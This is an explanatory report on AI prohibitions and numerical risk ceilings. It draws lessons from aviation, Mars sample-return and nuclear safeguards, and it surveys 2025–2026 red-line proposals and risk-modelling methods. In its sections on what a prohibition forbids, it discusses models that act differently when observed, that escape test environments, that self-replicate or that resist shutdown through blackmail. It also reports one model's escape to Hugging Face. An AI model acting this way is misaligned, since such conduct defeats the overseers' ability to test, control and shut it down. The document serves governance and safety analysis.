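Hidden failures can also leave a system without a working backup. Suppose the second unit can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. On average there is a 0.5% chance that it has already failed when the crew needs it, which raises the risk of losing the system from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 20 million per hour. The US rule therefore requires manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures as far as practical, or else to minimise how long they stay hidden. It exempts systems that would meet the main requirements even with the hidden failure present.

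The last row of the table shows why backups must be independent. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) lists backup systems, isolation between systems and high-quality parts among the ways to make a design safe, and warns that any one of them is seldom enough alone. The agency issued the current revision of this guidance in August 2024, according to the reference article *AC 25.1309-1*. An AI developer who used one copy of a model to monitor another would also lack an independent backup, since a single trick might fool both.

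The single-failure rule applies only to failures that would be catastrophic, and engineers have to decide which ones those are. If they wrongly classify a failure as less serious, they may approve a design in which a single broken part can cause it.

### Bringing samples back from Mars

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmfully contaminating other worlds and to avoid harmful changes to Earth's environment from material that spacecraft bring back. The treaty sets no numerical limits. Those come from the voluntary planetary protection policy of the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body.

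COSPAR used probability limits even before the treaty. A presentation published by the National Academies quotes a 1964 resolution with two tentative limits. The chance that a spacecraft meant to land on another planet carried a single living organism was to be less than 1 in 10,000. For an unsterilised spacecraft meant only to fly past or orbit a planet, the chance of hitting it by accident was to be no more than 3 in 100,000.

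For outbound missions, the current policy, COSPAR (2026), generally limits the chance of contaminating another world to 1 in 1,000 during the period when scientists will search it for life. For icy moons such as Europa, the limit is 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 years. Engineers preparing a Mars lander mostly count bacterial spores instead. An ordinary lander may carry up to 500,000 spores, averaging no more than 300 per square metre. These figures developed from a probability target of 1 in 10,000, but technicians can check them by taking samples from the spacecraft and growing whatever they find.

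The rules are stricter for spacecraft returning from Mars, because a mistake could affect Earth. COSPAR imposes an "absolute prohibition of destructive impact upon return" and requires containment of the samples and of any unsterilised hardware that touched the planet. The previous version of the policy, COSPAR (2024), barred the spacecraft from returning to Earth or the Moon if the container might have been damaged and nobody could sterilise the sample.

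European missions also have a numerical limit for the return journey. ECSS (2019), a standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle 10 nanometres or more across during the first 100 years after launch from Mars. Ten nanometres is a tenth of the size of the smallest microbes that concerned the experts who reviewed the limit. The standard classifies any such release as catastrophic. Scientists do not expect a release to cause a catastrophe, but they know too little about Mars to rule one out.

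The rule is slightly different for particles between 10 and 50 nanometres. The release of a single particle may be tolerable if engineers cannot contain particles of this size without making the whole system less reliable, and if independent reviewers agree that the designers have done the best they can at reasonable cost. This is close to the British idea of a tolerable band, except that particle size defines the band instead of risk.

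The European Space Agency (ESA) handbook *ESSB-HB-U-006* (2026) describes the one-in-a-million figure as a practical convention. Two expert studies for ESA endorsed it because regulators in other fields already treated it as the gold standard. ESA may reconsider it if recent pandemics have changed how much risk the public will accept.

ESA's engineers tried to meet the limit for an orbiter in a joint mission with NASA. Under the original plan, the orbiter would release a capsule of samples about a week before reaching Earth, steer away, and spend at least a century in orbit around the Sun. The engineers built event sequences and fault trees to cover the ways the orbiter might hit Earth by mistake. They also assumed that no Martian organism would die during years of cold and radiation in space.

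But engineers used the analysis to check whether the orbiter had enough backups and to decide what controllers should do if one failed. ESA explains that they were not trying to calculate the true probability, which is hard to determine for a new spacecraft on a new kind of mission. Meeting the limit in the analysis was therefore weak evidence that the real risk was below one in a million.

A fixed rule also required that, with a few exceptions, no release be possible unless three independent failures or errors happened together. Collisions with space debris could not meet this rule because one large enough piece might wreck the spacecraft, so engineers had to show that a collision was very unlikely. The spacecraft's structure had no backup, so they relied on strong construction and testing.

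The absolute prohibition on destructive impact is harder to apply literally, because engineers can make a crash very unlikely but cannot rule it out. In practice, the prohibition becomes something like a strict ceiling on the probability of a crash. Mission controllers can, however, fully obey a rule against bringing a damaged container home. The European standard requires reviews before a spacecraft sets course for Earth and again before it commits to entering the atmosphere, when controllers can still decide not to proceed. Nobody has yet brought a sample back from Mars, so these rules remain untested there.

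### Counting plutonium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states have promised never to make nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks this by tracking their nuclear material. Under a comprehensive agreement with the agency, a state may not remove material from peaceful use to make weapons "or for purposes unknown". Inspectors who find plutonium missing therefore do not have to prove that the government is building a bomb.

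The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates how quickly a state could turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, and uses that estimate to decide how soon inspectors need to notice that material is missing.

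| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they may also aim to meet a required probability of detection. For example, a government that wants 8 kg of plutonium might secretly replace four canisters with dummies in a store of 100 canisters that each hold 2 kg. If inspectors measure 16 canisters at random, and always recognise a dummy when they measure one, they have about a 51% chance of finding at least one. Measuring 44 raises the chance to about 91%.

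A 91% chance of detecting a theft of plutonium leaves a 9% chance of missing it. The chance of a bomb is a different number because it also depends on whether the government tries to steal the plutonium, which the IAEA does not estimate. The IAEA analyses the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb without judging whether the state intends to use them. It also regards the deterrent effect of inspections as essentially impossible to quantify.

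The number is therefore much easier to defend than a probability of nuclear war. Inspectors can raise it by opening more canisters, and a government can check their arithmetic without having to agree with anyone about its own intentions.

Measuring declared nuclear material does not reveal undeclared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency had concentrated on material at the sites states declared. In the 1990s it had to strengthen its system after undeclared material and activities were discovered at other sites in some states that already had comprehensive safeguards agreements. A new model agreement in 1997 gave inspectors additional powers, and the agency now looks at a state's nuclear activities as a whole.

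The prohibition also has exceptions. A state with a comprehensive agreement may withdraw material from inspection to fuel a naval reactor, after making arrangements with the agency. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at selected facilities. Safeguards still apply in nearly every country, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

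### What the fixed rules cover

The fixed rules that work best in these regimes concern things an inspector can observe: whether an aircraft has a second control unit, whether the Navy has records for a hull, whether a sample container is damaged, or whether a canister contains plutonium. Numerical limits cover what inspectors cannot observe directly, such as rare combinations of failures or the contents of unopened canisters. The ban on destructive impact does not fit this pattern well, and engineers have had to support it with backups and probability estimates.

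The limit on releasing Martian particles concerns the chance that a particle gets out, and the detection goals for plutonium concern the chance that a theft goes unnoticed. Neither measures the probability of harm, so governments can accept these numbers while disagreeing about whether Martian microbes exist or which of their neighbours want nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could similarly limit the chance that someone steals a dangerous model, or require a minimum chance of detecting a forbidden training run, before anyone can reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

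## The top tier: what an AI prohibition forbids

How well states can enforce an AI prohibition depends heavily on whether it forbids a use, a capability, a behaviour, or an activity such as training a very large model. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, much as nuclear inspectors count canisters, but it is much harder to find out what an AI system would do in an untested situation.

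| What the rule forbids | Example | What an inspector could observe | When a breach shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | Using AI to help build a biological weapon | Chat logs, orders for DNA and laboratory equipment | After someone already has a capable model |
| A capability | Being able to copy itself to other computers without permission | Results of tests on the model | After training, though perhaps before release |
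| A behaviour | Evading shutdown | Test results, activity logs, incident reports | In a test, or else when it happens for real |
| An activity | Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Chips, electricity consumption, the work a data centre is doing | Before anyone has finished the model |

### Uses and capabilities

A ban on a use is usually the easiest to agree on, because honest users lose nothing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the UN Security Council a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he offered it as an example of a narrow agreement that all countries could support.

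A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would add little on its own. The Biological Weapons Convention has forbidden its parties to develop them since 1975, with or without AI, and terrorists are unlikely to obey a new rule. A company might notice a suspicious conversation in its logs, but it cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded. By the time an inspector finds a breach, someone already has a model that can help with a weapon. The ban would do more if it also required developers to make their models refuse requests for such help, or to keep the most dangerous models from the public.

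A ban on a capability can take effect before the developer releases the model. The experts whom The Future Society brought together in December 2025 suggested using "uplift studies" to test for dangerous manipulation abilities. These studies compare what people achieve alone, what they achieve with an AI's help, and what the AI achieves by itself. The experts found it hard to say how much manipulation should count as a breach.

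Self-replication seems easier to define. Testers could give a model access to its own files and to an empty server in a closed network, then see whether it can start a working copy of itself there. A model that succeeds has the capability, but one that fails may have it too, if the testers gave it poor instructions or it hid what it can do. Participants at the same meeting said that some advanced systems already act differently when they detect that they are being observed.

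A ban on self-replication is also awkward because, to copy itself, a model has to move large files, rent a server and install software, which are ordinary jobs for a system administrator. A model that can do these jobs for a customer can probably do them for itself. Banning the capability would therefore outlaw a useful product, while banning replication *without permission* would only restrict the model's behaviour.

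### Behaviours and activities

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, proposed a behavioural test in September 2026. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that an AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off.

Developers can look for such behaviour in tests, where it does no damage, but they cannot show that it will never happen. Suppose a developer tells a model 30,000 times that it is about to be shut down, and the model never resists. The developer can then be 95% confident that the model resists less than once in 10,000 times. If users end 10 million sessions a day, the model could still resist nearly 1,000 times daily. This holds only if the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

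In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A ban on escaping would have been breached, but only once the model was out. Governments would also have had to decide who was at fault, since a model cannot be party to a treaty. In practice, a ban on a model's behaviour requires developers to prevent something they do not fully control.

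The largest AI activities leave physical traces. Training a frontier model, for example, takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so inspectors have a chance to stop it before the model is complete.

The experts at The Future Society's meeting also discussed banning narrower activities, such as letting models update themselves continuously while in use, or giving advanced models direct access to the hardware that runs them or to large financial services. An inspector could check what access a company has granted without judging the model's intentions. But the experts warned that a capable model might gain access through security flaws or persuade people to act for it.

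### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known request for prohibitions is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Twelve Nobel Prize winners and ten former heads of state and ministers signed it. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

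The Call is only a few paragraphs long and leaves the choice of red lines to governments. The campaign has published examples separately:

- It would forbid people to let AI launch nuclear weapons, to use weapons that kill without meaningful human control, to run mass surveillance or social scoring, and to pass off an AI as a human.
- It would also forbid AI systems that help to build weapons of mass destruction, that can replicate or greatly improve themselves without permission, or that nobody can shut down immediately. Nobody could release AI agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure without controls.

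Some prohibitions would be much easier to enforce than others. An inspector can check whether a public chatbot poses as a human by asking it. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country is likely to let foreigners examine its command systems.

Leaving the red lines unspecified probably helped the campaign attract people who disagree about which dangers matter most. The Call mentions engineered pandemics, manipulation of children, human rights violations and mass unemployment. Some of these may not suit a prohibition. Mass unemployment, for example, would probably result from many business decisions, each harmless by itself.

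### A draft ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, went further in November 2025 and drafted a whole treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. Nobody can inspect a superintelligence that does not exist yet, so the draft restricts what a developer would need to build one:

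- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring. Smaller ones need neither.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- States must restrict research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

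The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. At half their top speed, 16 H100s can perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 low-precision operations a second, so they would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A developer who wanted to finish in a week would have to link about 100 such clusters and hide them all. The coalition would try to find them by tracking chip sales, monitoring electricity use, carrying out inspections and relying on whistleblowers.

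The compute limits are guesses. MIRI concedes that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and it chose a low limit because setting one too high could be disastrous. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much compute as the draft would allow, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much.

The parties could change the limits later and would probably need to. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's amount each year, then after three years a model trained at the limit would match one that takes 27 times as much compute today. The restrictions on research should slow this, but they are much harder to enforce than the compute limits because a researcher can work on a new idea without a building full of chips. Inspectors would therefore depend more on interviews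 and whistleblowers.

MIRI's proposal also requires nearly every country to take part. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### The EU's prohibited practices

The European Union's AI Act already has a top tier of prohibitions. Article 5, which took effect in February 2025, bans eight practices, including social scoring, collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

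Nearly all of these prohibitions ban particular uses of AI, and several have exceptions. Employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may still use live facial recognition in public places to look for a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack.

The ban on manipulation covers only techniques that cause significant harm or are "reasonably likely" to do so. Regulators therefore have to judge how likely harm is before they can say whether a system belongs in the top tier, but the Act gives them no numerical threshold.

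The EU sets no numerical limits on risks below the prohibitions either. Companies that make "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must reduce the remaining risk until they can judge it acceptable. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but the EU's code of practice lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

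This is less of a problem for the harms Article 5 covers than it would be for a catastrophe. If an employer secretly monitors its workers' emotions, a regulator who finds out a year later can still stop the practice and fine the company, but no regulator can undo a pandemic. The Act also exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, which might include some of the most dangerous systems. The Act shows that governments can agree on binding AI prohibitions, but it offers little guidance on how they would enforce one against a catastrophic risk.

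### Can the probability of a harm be zero?

Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to provide "hard guarantees for the highest-severity risks". Taken literally, a hard guarantee means the probability of such a harm must be zero.

The argument for zero risk is strongest when the harm is permanent. If humanity faced a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, it would have about a 10% chance of dying out within a century and a 63% chance within a thousand years. Any constant annual risk would make extinction almost certain over a long enough time. A ceiling that falls over time can prevent this. If the permitted risk started at 1 in 1,000 per year and halved every ten years, the total risk over all future time would be about 2%.

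No industry achieves zero risk in practice. An airliner that satisfies the single-failure rule can still lose both its control units, and a reactor that passes its deterministic analysis has been shown to cope only with the accidents its engineers listed. Mathematical proofs are also limited, because they cover only what can be defined exactly. Programmers can prove that a program never sends data to a certain address, but nobody has an exact definition of helping to build a biological weapon, since the same answer about growing bacteria could help a student or a terrorist.

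No one can firmly guarantee that today's AI models are safe, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until that research succeeds, a regulator who insisted on zero risk would have to ban every powerful model.

Insisting on zero risk could also make the world more dangerous. Suppose an AI system would cut the yearly chance of a devastating pandemic from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, but would add a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster itself. The regulator would have to forbid it, even though people would be much safer with it.

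One can argue for banning superintelligence without demanding zero risk. MIRI's researchers note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely. A ceiling of one in a million would rule out a 10% risk as firmly as a ban would.

When a developer claims to have reduced the risk to one in ten million, a ceiling requires regulators to assess the claim, but a ban allows them to refuse to consider it unless the parties agree to lift the ban. This is an advantage of a ban while nobody can assess such claims reliably.

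### Forbidding an activity instead

The absolute rule applies to what people do, such as training a model above 10^24 FLOP, because a government can promise that nobody on its territory will do this and other governments can check. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can verify. No government can promise that an AI system will never cause a catastrophe, so the rule allows the chance of harm to stay above zero.

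The ban also stops harmless models. In 2019 OpenAI at first held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. A ban then on anything more capable would have prohibited years of models that turned out to be mostly harmless. A ban today would probably delay scientific discoveries too. Amodei told the Security Council about a molecular machine, announced by Anthropic, that might offer a new way to edit genes and be useful in gene therapy.

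MIRI accepts that its agreement would mean losing some of AI's benefits, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead in AI. Inspections could also expose confidential information. The agreement might help authoritarian governments, though MIRI thinks this danger is greater on the present course. People could keep using existing AI.

Whether the ban is worth these costs depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose the forbidden models would have brought benefits worth $20 trillion, and the ban is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. If governments value each death averted at $10 million, the catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion. The ban is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% could easily support it, but someone who thinks it is 0.1% would not.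 Inspectors enforcing a ban on an activity don't have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, but the governments that adopt the ban still need a rough estimate.

A compute limit also does nothing about dangerous models that already exist, and it could concentrate power. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, warned the Security Council about an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. A ban run by the United States and China would widen that asymmetry if they exempted their own military projects. The experts at The Future Society's meeting thought governments were likely to cite national security to get around red lines.

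### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Most of the main proposals that autumn were for testing and monitoring AI, but Türk asked the countries that host or supply AI developers to agree on red lines for what the technology must never do.

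On 22 September leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting but would not be prohibited. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

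The Security Council met the next day and heard several proposals from the AI field:

- Besides the ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, Amodei wanted ways for states to assess frontier AI and verify each other's commitments. He also proposed global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.
- Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe.
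- Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for shared reporting of incidents and for agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

Altman's principle comes closest to a general prohibition, because it would forbid companies from building a system until they had evidence of its safety. Governments would have to decide how strong the evidence must be, and developers would need to produce some of that evidence before they had a finished model to test.

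The US government rejected international controls on AI, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, as Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control AI. China's representative called for international cooperation and equal attention to development and safety.

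At the end of September, AI executives signed an accord that Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes as "morally binding". MIRI's treaty could not work without the United States, and The Future Society's experts thought any universal red line on loss of control would first require coordination between the United States and China.

Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call and promised to build shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French group behind the Global Call, thinks the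 Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Macron has since argued that countries should require agreement to its principles for market access, according to allAfrica (2026).

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks. He wanted them to develop it within a year and add independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His list of elements for the framework included shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation, but no prohibitions, though he separately asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The next day he told the Security Council that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*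 (2026).

The Global Call's deadline will therefore almost certainly pass without an agreement. In early December 2026, governments had not agreed on a set of red lines, and Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the month, was still asking them to start talks on a framework that might not include any. Even if they keep to his timetable, they will finish about a year after the deadline.

A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons may have the best prospects, since hardly any government would openly defend such weapons, but compliance would be among the hardest to inspect. A limit on training compute would be much easier to check, but Amodei, Altman and Bengio did not include one in the proposals that Xinhua reported from the Security Council.

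## The lower tier: setting and testing a numerical ceiling

Banning the largest training runs, or the use of AI to build weapons, would still leave many powerful models legal. The lower tier of a hybrid limit caps the risk from these models. Even under a numerical rule such as "no more than a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe", two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

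### What a ceiling has to specify

A numerical ceiling must specify the size of the harm it covers. A California law, SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, as Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop review of AI risk modelling. The AI company xAI sets its threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). A single threshold treats an attack that kills 101 people like a pandemic that kills 100 million, which is a reason to copy Britain's nuclear regulator and set a separate frequency limit for each size of harm.

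The ceiling also needs a time period, such as a year or a lifetime. Negotiators must decide whether the ceiling applies to each model or to all models together, since a limit on each one would not cap the total risk. Assessors have to know whether they are judging the model alone or the whole system, including any tools that let it browse the web or run code.

A ceiling can limit total risk, which includes attacks that would happen without AI, or marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. Since every estimate is uncertain, the rule must also specify which figure to compare with the ceiling. This could be the central estimate, the average, or a cautious figure such as the 95th percentile, which assessors think the true value has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

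A complete ceiling might allow each AI system to add at most 0.0001 attacks a year that kill more than 1,000 people, compared with a world without AI, at the 95th percentile of the estimate.

### An invented attack

Suppose terrorists attempt two attacks a year, each of which would kill more than 1,000 people if it succeeded. Each attempt has a 0.0005 chance of success without AI and a 0.005 chance with full access to a new model.

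- Without the model, the world can expect 0.001 successful attacks a year (2 × 0.0005), or one every 1,000 years.
- With the model and no safeguards, it can expect 0.01 a year (2 × 0.005).
- The model therefore adds 0.009 a year.
- Safeguards that remove 99% of this addition leave 0.00009.

No developer could comply with a ceiling of 0.0001 on total risk, because the risk in a world without any AI is already ten times that. If the ceiling applies to marginal risk, the developer's 0.00009 falls just below it.

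But nobody knows these probabilities exactly. Suppose the uncertainty follows a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, and the 95th percentile is ten times the central estimate. Whether the risk meets the ceiling then depends on which figure from the distribution the rule uses.

| Figure compared with the ceiling of 0.0001 | Added attacks per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate (median) | 0.00009 | Under the ceiling |
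| Average (mean) | 0.00024 | 2.4 times the ceiling |
| 95th percentile | 0.0009 | 9 times the ceiling |

The developer who passes on the central estimate still has about a 47% chance of actually exceeding the ceiling. That is a weak guarantee against mass death, so a treaty should probably use a high percentile of the estimate instead. With the same uncertainty, safeguards would then have to remove about 99.9% of the added risk.

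The result also depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they remove 98% instead of 99%, the addition doubles to 0.00018, and the model exceeds the ceiling even on the central estimate.

### Building an estimate from scenarios

The hard part is finding figures like 0.0005 and 0.005. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a method with six steps:

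1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity this gives 560 combinations, which assessors cut to a small set that is plausible and representative.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate all of these for a world without AI, using incident reports and statistics.
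4. Choose tests that indicate how much an AI model could help, mostly standard benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how much each figure would change if attackers had a model with a given test result.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of yearly harm.

In the fifth step, experts take one benchmark task and assume it is the hardest that a model can solve more than nine times in ten. They might then estimate the probability that a criminal gang with that model would develop a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again.

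Experts repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Their answers form a curve that maps test results to risk. A regulator can use the curve to estimate a new model's risk without calling the experts back, and to convert a risk ceiling into a tripwire on test results.

The last step uses ordinary probability. Suppose an attacker trying to steal company data can get in by tricking an employee, which works 20% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 10% of the time. If the two methods succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is 28%. If the attacker must then spread through the network, with a 30% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 8.4% of the time.

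Since the experts gave ranges, a computer picks a value from each range, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of possible harm, from which a regulator can read the median, the mean or the 95th percentile.

To compare a model with a ceiling, Murray and colleagues would first work out how each scenario relates to the wider group of risks it represents. They would then convert the general ceiling into one for that scenario, calculate how strong the safeguards must be, and check whether the real safeguards are that strong.

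### Nine cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. It compares a world without AI, a world with the best AI of October 2025, and a world with a future AI that could solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. At the time, a leading model could solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and another could solve 12.5% of those in BountyBench, which uses real software.

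Estimated yearly damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of 2025, and rose again with the future AI. The estimate for amateur phishing rose the most, because AI can gather information about victims and write personal emails to them. In some scenarios damage rose mainly because AI attracted more attackers, and in others because it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

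The estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. This may be because current AI tools mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The drop may instead be an artefact of the method, because the estimators gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges for attacks with AI than for the baseline, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean. A developer could therefore bring a model under a ceiling on mean risk by expressing more confidence, without changing the central estimate.

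Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The full set of questions required 50 estimates per person, each with a range and a written reason, and a second round followed.

For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences compound, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times higher than the model's. If the same gap appeared in a licensing decision, the choice of estimator could determine the outcome.

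The human estimates were also so skewed that their mean lay above the middle half of the distribution, so the choice between median and mean matters. A 95th percentile has a different weakness because it depends on experts knowing how uncertain they are. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, but among the nine, the correlation between how far a guess was from the others and how wide its range was varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

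Murray and colleagues left out safeguards and any new defences. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions but consider the results useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. A regulator cannot apply a numerical ceiling using only a ranking of nine attacks, because the ranking does not show whether any of them is below 0.0001 a year.

### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

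The Berkeley researchers Jackson and colleagues start from the threshold and ask which facts a regulator could use to determine that AI had crossed it. They propose to connect these facts as variables in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which others. Each variable has a set of possible states, and the modeller gives the probability of each state for every combination of states of the variables that influence that variable.

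A tiny network might have one arrow, from the quality of malware an AI can write to the success of a break-in. Say there is a 20% chance that the malware is as good as an expert's. A break-in succeeds 10% of the time with expert-level malware and 1% of the time otherwise, so the overall chance of success is 2.8%. If a test shows that the AI does write expert-level malware, the estimate rises to 10%. The network also works backwards, so if investigators learn only that a break-in succeeded, the chance that the malware was expert-level rises from 20% to 71%.

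Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates, but only for one attack at a time. Jackson and colleagues want networks that cover the attackers, the defences and how people use the AI. These networks would end in a variable with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". Regulators could update the probability of "intolerable" as they add evidence. They could also vary one input at a time to find which matters most, and set intermediate limits on it.

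Experts supply the starting probabilities where data are scarce. The network counts each expert's opinion as a certain number of observations, with more for a confident expert. If an opinion counts as 20 observed attacks, records of 200 real attacks will largely override it. Researchers have used such networks for ship collisions, ecological damage and accidents that spread from one part of a chemical plant to another, all of which have little data.

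Large networks are hard to build. If ten two-state variables influence an eleventh, the modeller has to fill in probabilities for 1,024 combinations. A standard network also cannot contain a loop, so it is hard to use one to model attackers and defenders who adapt to each other.

Jackson and colleagues suggest several ways to test a network, including whether it would have predicted real events from earlier data. They mention two campaigns that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. In the other, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group. These campaigns are a good test of a network's predictions about cyberattacks, but a network that passes could still be badly wrong about a pandemic.

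The paper uses phishing to illustrate how to find out where AI stands relative to a ceiling. It does not propose a definitive threshold, so someone else has to choose the ceiling.

### Coarse probability bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, consider precise probabilities unjustified for new or very rare events. Under their method, assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically an order of magnitude wide. For example, an assessor might put the chance of an attack between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

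The assessment is meant to cover many risks roughly instead of a few in detail, on the view that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors consider an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each of these in turn at its highest plausible level while the rest stay the same, and look for harms that become possible. They record their reasons and assumptions, and a software workbook combines the results into a report card.

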